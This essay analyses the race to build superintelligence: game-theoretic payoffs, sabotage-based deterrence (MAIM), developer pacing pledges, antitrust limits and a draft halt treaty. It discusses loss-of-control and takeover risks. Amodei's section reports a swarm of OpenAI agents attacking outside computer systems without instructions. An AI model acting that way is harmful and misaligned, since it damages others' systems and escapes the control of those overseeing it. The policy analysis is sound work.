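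Rivals will keep up if their spies can steal American research. Better security could prevent the theft, but a rival that then sees itself falling hopelessly behind has a reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might choose a limited strike, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In one war game about such a race, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

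Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger, all of them unlikely to help:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The project might stay secret, but its construction sites, electricity use and staff would be hard to hide.
- Rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, in which nobody has months to spare for safety.

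Advocates of racing can answer that nuclear deterrence would protect the data centres. Delaney gives this as a reason to doubt that China would attack, since nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. But advocates who expect superintelligence to defeat deterrence are relying on deterrence to hold until the project is complete and then fail. A rival with the same expectation would know that it had to act while its own threats still worked. The United States could try to reassure China by promising not to use its advantage to overthrow the Chinese government, or by building that limit into its AI systems. Delaney doubts that such promises would be binding, because nobody could force the United States to keep them once it had the advantage.

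The next danger is loss of control, because a system powerful enough to defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped. The sudden leap that racers expect would leave little time to check whether control methods that had worked on weaker systems still worked. In an example from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing doubles the speed of development, so researchers have each generation of AI for half as long before the next one replaces it and get less safety work out of it.

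The racers' best response is that AI will do much of the safety research itself, and that their lead lets them stop when something looks wrong. But how long they can stop depends on the size of the lead, and a lead of about three months would not allow a long stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that testing for dangerous behaviour is of little use to a developer that can't risk acting on the results. Some protections, such as laws and treaties, are also slow to put in place for reasons that more capable AI will not fix.

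Even an AI system that people can control might defeat the purpose of a democratic lead. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup far more likely, and that a hurried, secret project is the worst setting for designing checks on that power. Supporters of racing might say that an American system would at least start out under elected leaders and courts. That makes an American victory better than a Chinese one for people who value democracy, but it gives them no reason to hurry.

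### What the payoffs depend on

Both papers conclude that the race is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that make the race a prisoner's dilemma, then change one number at a time. The last column of the table, which does not appear in either paper, shows how confident a country would need to be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
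|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row. But racing still never does worse than restraint there, and it does better if the rival races. Their case for holding back therefore depends on the step from 3 to 5, which they justify by the benefits of working together and the available ways to check and enforce an agreement. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers. Someone who doubts that an agreement with China would work can accept their points about danger and still want to race.

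Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. To prefer restraint, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back, far more than the 11% in the table. A 15% risk that racing leads to war would reverse the choice, because it would raise the total risk of racing to about 24%, above the 20% risk of restraint. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how likely a rival is to attack.

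Neither paper shows that a country should hold back when its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think no rival is certain to race. They would rather change what the rival does, through cooperation or perhaps deterrence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agree with those who want to win the race that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others. They therefore expect great powers to sabotage a rival's attempt to build it, because the rival could subdue them if it kept control of the system, or destroy them if it lost control. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from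 trying to build superintelligence.

A state carrying out the threat might begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and move on to open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could physically attack data centres or their power supply, and finally strike targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", the proposal's term for the extreme form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement.

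The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to act before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

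They argue that sabotage is feasible for now. Frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But for MAIM to be stable, governments would have to tell each other what they would not tolerate and agree on ways to inspect each other's projects. They would also have to put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid making them so secure that only missiles could stop the projects.

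Delaney notes that someone who preferred an American victory would protect data centres, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Someone who preferred mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would leave data centres short of the highest level of security. The obvious drawback is that foreign agents who can sabotage a laboratory can also steal from it.

### Could a rival see the moment to act?

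A government can't act on this threat unless it knows how close its rival is. Arnold argues that chips, compute and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may be poor guides to progress. Better algorithms matter too, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that they can take foreign governments by surprise. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake. It might also miss a real breakthrough. If each side knows that the other could make these errors, both have a reason to strike early. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time.

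In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The automation of AI research, however, is gradual. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. He also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

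Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. In the worst case, the rival would learn from a small act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

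They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good answer to someone who would otherwise race, but a weaker one to someone who prefers an agreement with inspections from the start. The example of cyberattacks on a power grid is not quite parallel, because a power outage is obvious to everyone.

### Would sabotage work, and would it start a war?

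Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and owners, and operators could switch off the power before an attack got far. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, China and the United States routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

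The threat of delay may be too mild to deter a state that thinks it could win permanent dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state that halts its programme out of fear of sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. The state may therefore as well continue its programme. Abecassis argues that to deter such a state, a rival would have to threaten much more than the state's AI project, with a far greater risk of war.

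Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone completely. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it protects its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, other states learn how serious its intentions are. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND group's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and sabotage is self-defence. That may be a fair moral judgement, but it would not prevent a war unless the state under attack shared it.

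Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided on whether deterrence would make nuclear war more or less likely, since an unrestrained race carries that risk too. They fear that if good security rules out quiet sabotage and leaves missiles as the only threat, a state might bomb a data centre that it wrongly believes holds its rival's most advanced project. They also expect sabotage to gradually lose its effect as better algorithms and hardware reduce the need for huge data centres.

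Delaney puts rough numbers on the dispute, with China as the state that is behind. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will respond with attacks that set American development back by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as proposed, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest a considerable risk of escalation even on a sympathetic reading of the theory.

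Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Other states can observe both far more easily than the abilities of an unreleased model, and stopping a project at that stage would leave a wider margin for error. It would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI for everyone. A later proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, combines mutual sabotage with an international organisation that controls compute. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect deterrence to lead towards cooperation, because states that can already threaten each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections, and because a promise to halt is worth little unless someone can detect and stop violations.

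## The case for developers slowing down together

Developers could agree to slow down without waiting for a treaty. A few companies build nearly all of the most capable models outside China, and their leaders know better than any government what those models can do. They could also act sooner than governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. If every company slowed by the same amount, none would fall behind the others, as a company that slows down alone usually does.

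### Earlier promises

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its April 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts safety to avoid being overtaken by a laggard. A laggard that promises to help the leader removes that reason.

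However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and it planned to settle the details case by case. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose, and Anthropic now builds some of the strongest models, but OpenAI still competes with it.

In June 2019 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, brought researchers and policy strategists to San Francisco to look for ways to cooperate on AGI. People from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain took part. Brian Tse, then at Oxford, led a session on Chinese developers. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, summarises the case for involving Chinese developers. AI researchers around the world share methods and values, so laboratories could keep working together on accidents, misuse and racing even while their governments quarrelled. No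 mechanism for this existed at the time. The group also worried that well-meant technical exchanges could have unforeseen uses that harmed a country's security.

Tse went on to found Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works with Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Duettmann and colleagues mention another hopeful sign from 2019, that Baidu had become the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an industry body, but Baidu left in 2020.

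The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that year.

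At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more modest and more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025 stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so the Seoul commitments had more effect than the letter. But each company sets its own threshold and judges its own models, and the others have no duty to stop when one company reaches its threshold.

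A developer's promise to stop on its own is also hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge not to train more powerful models unless its safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping would not help if competitors continued.

### The call to pace the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers, as of the current list. The signatories warn that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they ask nothing of their own employers.

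The signatories are notably senior and include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. Jan Leike, who attended the 2019 meeting as a DeepMind researcher, signed as an employee of Anthropic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, players in a stag hunt may go for the rabbit even if they privately want to cooperate. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

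Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown now. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

The first step is for each frontier developer to embed evaluators from an outside organisation, such as METR, with continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers this step essential for verifying any promise to go slower, because an outsider who sees only finished models can't tell how fast the next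 one is improving.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. So far, only the first step is in effect, and only at Anthropic, which adopted it voluntarily. Amodei wants governments to require it of the other frontier developers.

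Amodei says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to learn how to align later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models to make a delay useful.

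Two things persuaded Amodei that it was also urgent. He writes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside computer systems without instructions to do so. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

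His explanation answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but it implies that if safety research needs powerful models to study, the best time to slow down comes when those models are already dangerous. He does not explain how anyone will recognise the last safe moment.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Google's AI leaders agreed with Amodei within a day, according to Martin. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. But agreeing that the industry should slow down is easy, and Martin thinks the companies still see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. He attributes the preference for pacing over a pause to fatalism in the industry. If people expect somebody to invent the technology eventually, an indefinite pause looks impractical, but a slight slowdown might give safeguards time to catch up.

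### How much time pacing could buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also says developers could coordinate their pace without the United States losing its lead. With a lead of about three months, the United States could take an extra year or two and stay ahead only if something slowed China down as well.

Suppose the American lead is L months, and American developers drop to a fraction r of their normal speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. After t months, the Chinese have made t months of progress and the Americans have made rt. The Chinese draw level when

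t = L + rt, which gives t = L/(1 − r).

By then the Americans are (1 − r)t months behind their original schedule, which works out to exactly L. With a lead of three months, the results are:

| American speed | Time until China draws level | Total delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 3 months |
| Half | 6 months | 3 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 3 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time in total. If the lead is nine months, the longest current estimate, the delay would also be nine months, still short of Amodei's year or two. The delay could be somewhat longer if the slowdown itself or export controls also held Chinese developers back. Even so, the second step can't achieve what Amodei wants without either the third step or much tighter controls.

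Coordination among American companies alone would still be useful. At present, none of them can safely pause for even the three months by which they lead Chinese companies, because a company that pauses loses customers to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. An agreement would let them use the lead for safety, which many advocates of winning the race also say is its purpose.

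### Why an agreement might be illegal

The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects, raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause in an essay on recursive self-improvement. Felstead (2026) replied in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law, which protects competition, might forbid the agreement such a pause would require.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to produce less, buyers usually pay more, so courts generally condemn a plain agreement to limit output without asking whether the companies had good reasons. They weigh the benefits and harms of other agreements case by case. A pact to delay better models could fall into either group. Companies that make an illegal agreement risk criminal fines and private lawsuits for three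 times the damage, and their executives risk prison.

Good intentions may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. The Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. The case for a joint slowdown relies on a similar claim. Competitors have more freedom to write shared safety standards, provided the standards don't serve as a cover for limiting output. Agreeing on how to test a model is therefore much safer legally than agreeing on when to release it.

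European law is slightly more permissive. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines cooperation between AI developers under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which bans anti-competitive agreements but exempts some that promote technical progress. To qualify, an agreement must give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave a substantial part of that competition intact. Even OpenAI's charter promise raises a legal question, because it would turn two leading competitors into partners when one was close to building AGI.

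*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how the legal risk varies with the design. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses and so do the others doing similar work. They resume only when adequate safeguards are in place. The proposal has four versions:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely antitrust risk |
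|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each company | Low, if each decides alone |
| Joint agreement | A promise to one another | High |
| Shared auditor | A promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | Still substantial, because the companies agree through the auditor |
| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and pauses | Low, because the state imposes the limit |

The last column follows from the general legal rules above. The legally safest options are a pause without any mutual promise, which leaves each company exposed to its rivals, and a pause required by law, which no longer depends on the companies.

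Governments can permit such agreements in several ways. Congress could exempt a defined kind of agreement, perhaps only while an agency supervised it. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but a state or a private company could still sue. Two existing laws are partial precedents. The federal government used the Defense Production Act during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate with some protection from antitrust claims. Another law limits damages for research ventures that companies register with the government, which could help with shared safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes both legislation and guidance from regulators.

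Antitrust law already allows American companies to lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would restrain competition, so AI developers can jointly ask the government to slow them all down.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's name for AI in general.

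Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any tendency to break into computer systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent outside auditor would check again. An independent board committee would oversee these three layers and make sure the company fixed any problems.

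The accord is voluntary and had no dates at first. On December 3 the signatories met the administration's AI task force and accepted a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
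| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these commitments limits how fast capabilities improve, how much compute a company may use or how often it may release a model. Fixing a problem an auditor finds might delay a release, but a company could meet every deadline and still speed up. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

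The external auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the evaluators would have continuing access to the training process and could see whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. An auditor who visits once a year to confirm that certain controls exist could miss a broken promise. The accord allows either arrangement, so the quality of oversight depends largely on whom the companies hire and what they let them see.

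In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

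The accord does not solve the antitrust problem either. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful coordination would need government support. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the president's approval may make a federal antitrust case over those meetings less likely. But the commitments include no antitrust exemption for an agreement on the pace of AI development, and Trump's signature could not create an exemption binding on the courts.

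The task force that oversees the timetable formally adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies on the task force include Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, in 2025. Ferguson's presence could help if the companies ever seek permission to coordinate. Clayton's and Michael's positions will worry people who fear government capture, because they bring developers' safety work closer to the parts of the state most interested in military AI, although regular meetings still fall far short of control.

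### Chinese developers

A slowdown among the six signatories leaves out every Chinese developer, though some have made safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but METR's count of companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025 included none of the three. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed separate commitments through a Chinese industry association. These cover testing, internal safety teams and transparency, but do not limit the speed of development.

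Contacts between scientists have gone further than those between companies. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. That would cover the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement. But the participants could not commit their governments or any company.

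Companies have been more discreet. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held quiet talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Such meetings help each side learn what the other fears, but it has become harder to make further progress since American companies began accusing Chinese ones of copying their models.

Amodei's call gave Chinese developers little to respond to. His second step covers companies in democracies, and his third leaves dealing with China to governments. The leaders who endorsed his essay within a day all ran American companies, and the best-known signatories of the July statement also work for American companies. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about six weeks after the essay, which suggests that it felt no obligation to follow. It had strong commercial reasons to release the model, since it was behind and nobody had offered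 it anything in return for waiting.

### What the companies have done since September

American developers have not visibly slowed down either. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model so far, and Google described its new Gemini 4 Argon.

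Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after the essay in which Amodei, its leader, called for slower progress. By the company's figures, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a human professional. That was roughly double the score of Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and of GPT-6 Astra, from its main American rival, OpenAI, which each managed about 21%.

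This doesn't prove bad faith. Amodei's definition of pacing allows new models, and developers had probably done much of the work on these models before September. He had also promised outside evaluators rather than slower development. But no company has said what rate of progress would be too fast, so outsiders can't tell a paced release from an ordinary one.

Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", yet Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Delaying a listing spares a company some pressure from shareholders but doesn't slow its research. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. In its leaked prospectus, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a value above $2 trillion. On November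 19 it raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported, and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public good against profit, but investors who paid that price will still expect rapid growth.

Data on the underlying pace of progress are more informative than releases or listings. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), posted on November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how much models improve with more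 compute and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

Most of that acceleration came before September, so it can't show that OpenAI ignored the call. It does support Amodei's claim that progress had sped up in 2026, though only at one company and on one measure. OpenAI also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If it does, the companies will have very little time to turn their agreement in principle into limits.

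### Self-interest and the charge of a cartel

Amodei acknowledges that critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favor it. The suspicion is reasonable. A warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Expensive safety requirements are easier for a trillion-dollar company to meet than for a start-up, and a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit whichever company was ahead.

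The companies' defenders can reply that the call carried risks. Martin reports that AI stocks fell the following week, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The only step Amodei made binding applies to Anthropic alone, and embedded evaluators could find things that embarrass the company. More than a thousand employees, including some at companies well behind the leaders, had also asked for pacing tools two months earlier. The success of Anthropic's listing weakens this reply, because the warnings evidently did not frighten investors much. Amodei's motives don't determine whether he is right about the danger, but they are a reason to have someone other than the companies set the limits.

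An agreement to slow down can be criticized as a cartel because the companies would gain from it. Training the next model is one of their largest costs. If they all delayed it, they could keep selling their current models with less fear that a competitor would make them obsolete, and customers might pay higher prices for older technology.

A slowdown could avoid much of this if it covered only the most dangerous work, such as automated AI research, and left companies free to compete on price and service. An agency could approve the terms in public, admit new companies on equal conditions and end the arrangement when the danger passed. These safeguards would protect customers better than newcomers, some of whom could not afford a permanent team of evaluators. Developers of open-weight models would face a particular difficulty because no evaluator can supervise a model that anyone can run and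 modify.

Cartels tend to collapse because each member profits by secretly selling more than its share. Developers that agree to slow down would be similarly tempted to cheat in secret. Unlike cartel members, they could ask a court to enforce their agreement if it were lawful, but only against companies within that court's jurisdiction.

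## The case for an agreement between states: a halt or a shared project

No court has power over both OpenAI and Moonshot, but governments have power over the companies in their territory and can promise one another to use it. Some company heads have made their restraint depend on such promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists two examples from early 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

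People who want states to take responsibility for the problem disagree about how. Some want a halt to further development, while others want states to build advanced AI together so that nobody has a rival to beat. The idea of putting an international body in charge of a dangerous technology goes back at least to the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for atomic energy.

### A draft treaty for a halt

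The most detailed plan for a halt is a 15-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

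Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries act on dangers hundreds of times less likely. They also doubt that anything milder than a halt would work, because no regulator or company knows how to align a superintelligence. The halt has to cover every country. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

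The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This is a substitute for limiting what the model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
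| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that maximum. People could keep using them, since many are open-weight and impossible to recall, but nobody could improve them much.

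The treaty would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a facility that its government has declared and that other members can monitor, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold fits the training limits, because 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so the largest sites need constant monitoring. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

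### Why the treaty also restricts research

Limits on compute lose their effect if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without asking permission.

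The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites, where inspectors might miss it. An international office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

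This may be more practical than it sounds, because there are few relevant experts. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these experts, keep track of their jobs, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also pay the experts to work on something else, as an international programme did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

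The ban would still seriously intrude on scientific freedom, and its drafters say they dislike it. It also might not survive in an American court. The US government treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and in 1979 it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

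### Who would enforce a halt

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto changes that the technical staff make to the limits. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, poses a diplomatic problem because China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections under a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

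Members would normally not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that refused to join, and sales of other advanced chips to it would need approval. If that state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would turn to sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the treaty calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

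Leaving would also be hard. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a determined state might ignore these terms.

The threat of force resembles MAIM. David Abecassis, who had wanted MAIM to set an earlier threshold for action, helped to write this treaty, which sets the threshold at large training runs and hidden clusters. An attacker must also publish its reasons, hit only what enables the forbidden work, and stop once the threat has gone. But under the treaty, any unauthorised run above its limits is presumed to be an attempt at superintelligence, so training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3 could in principle give another state grounds to act, although the response would have to be proportionate.

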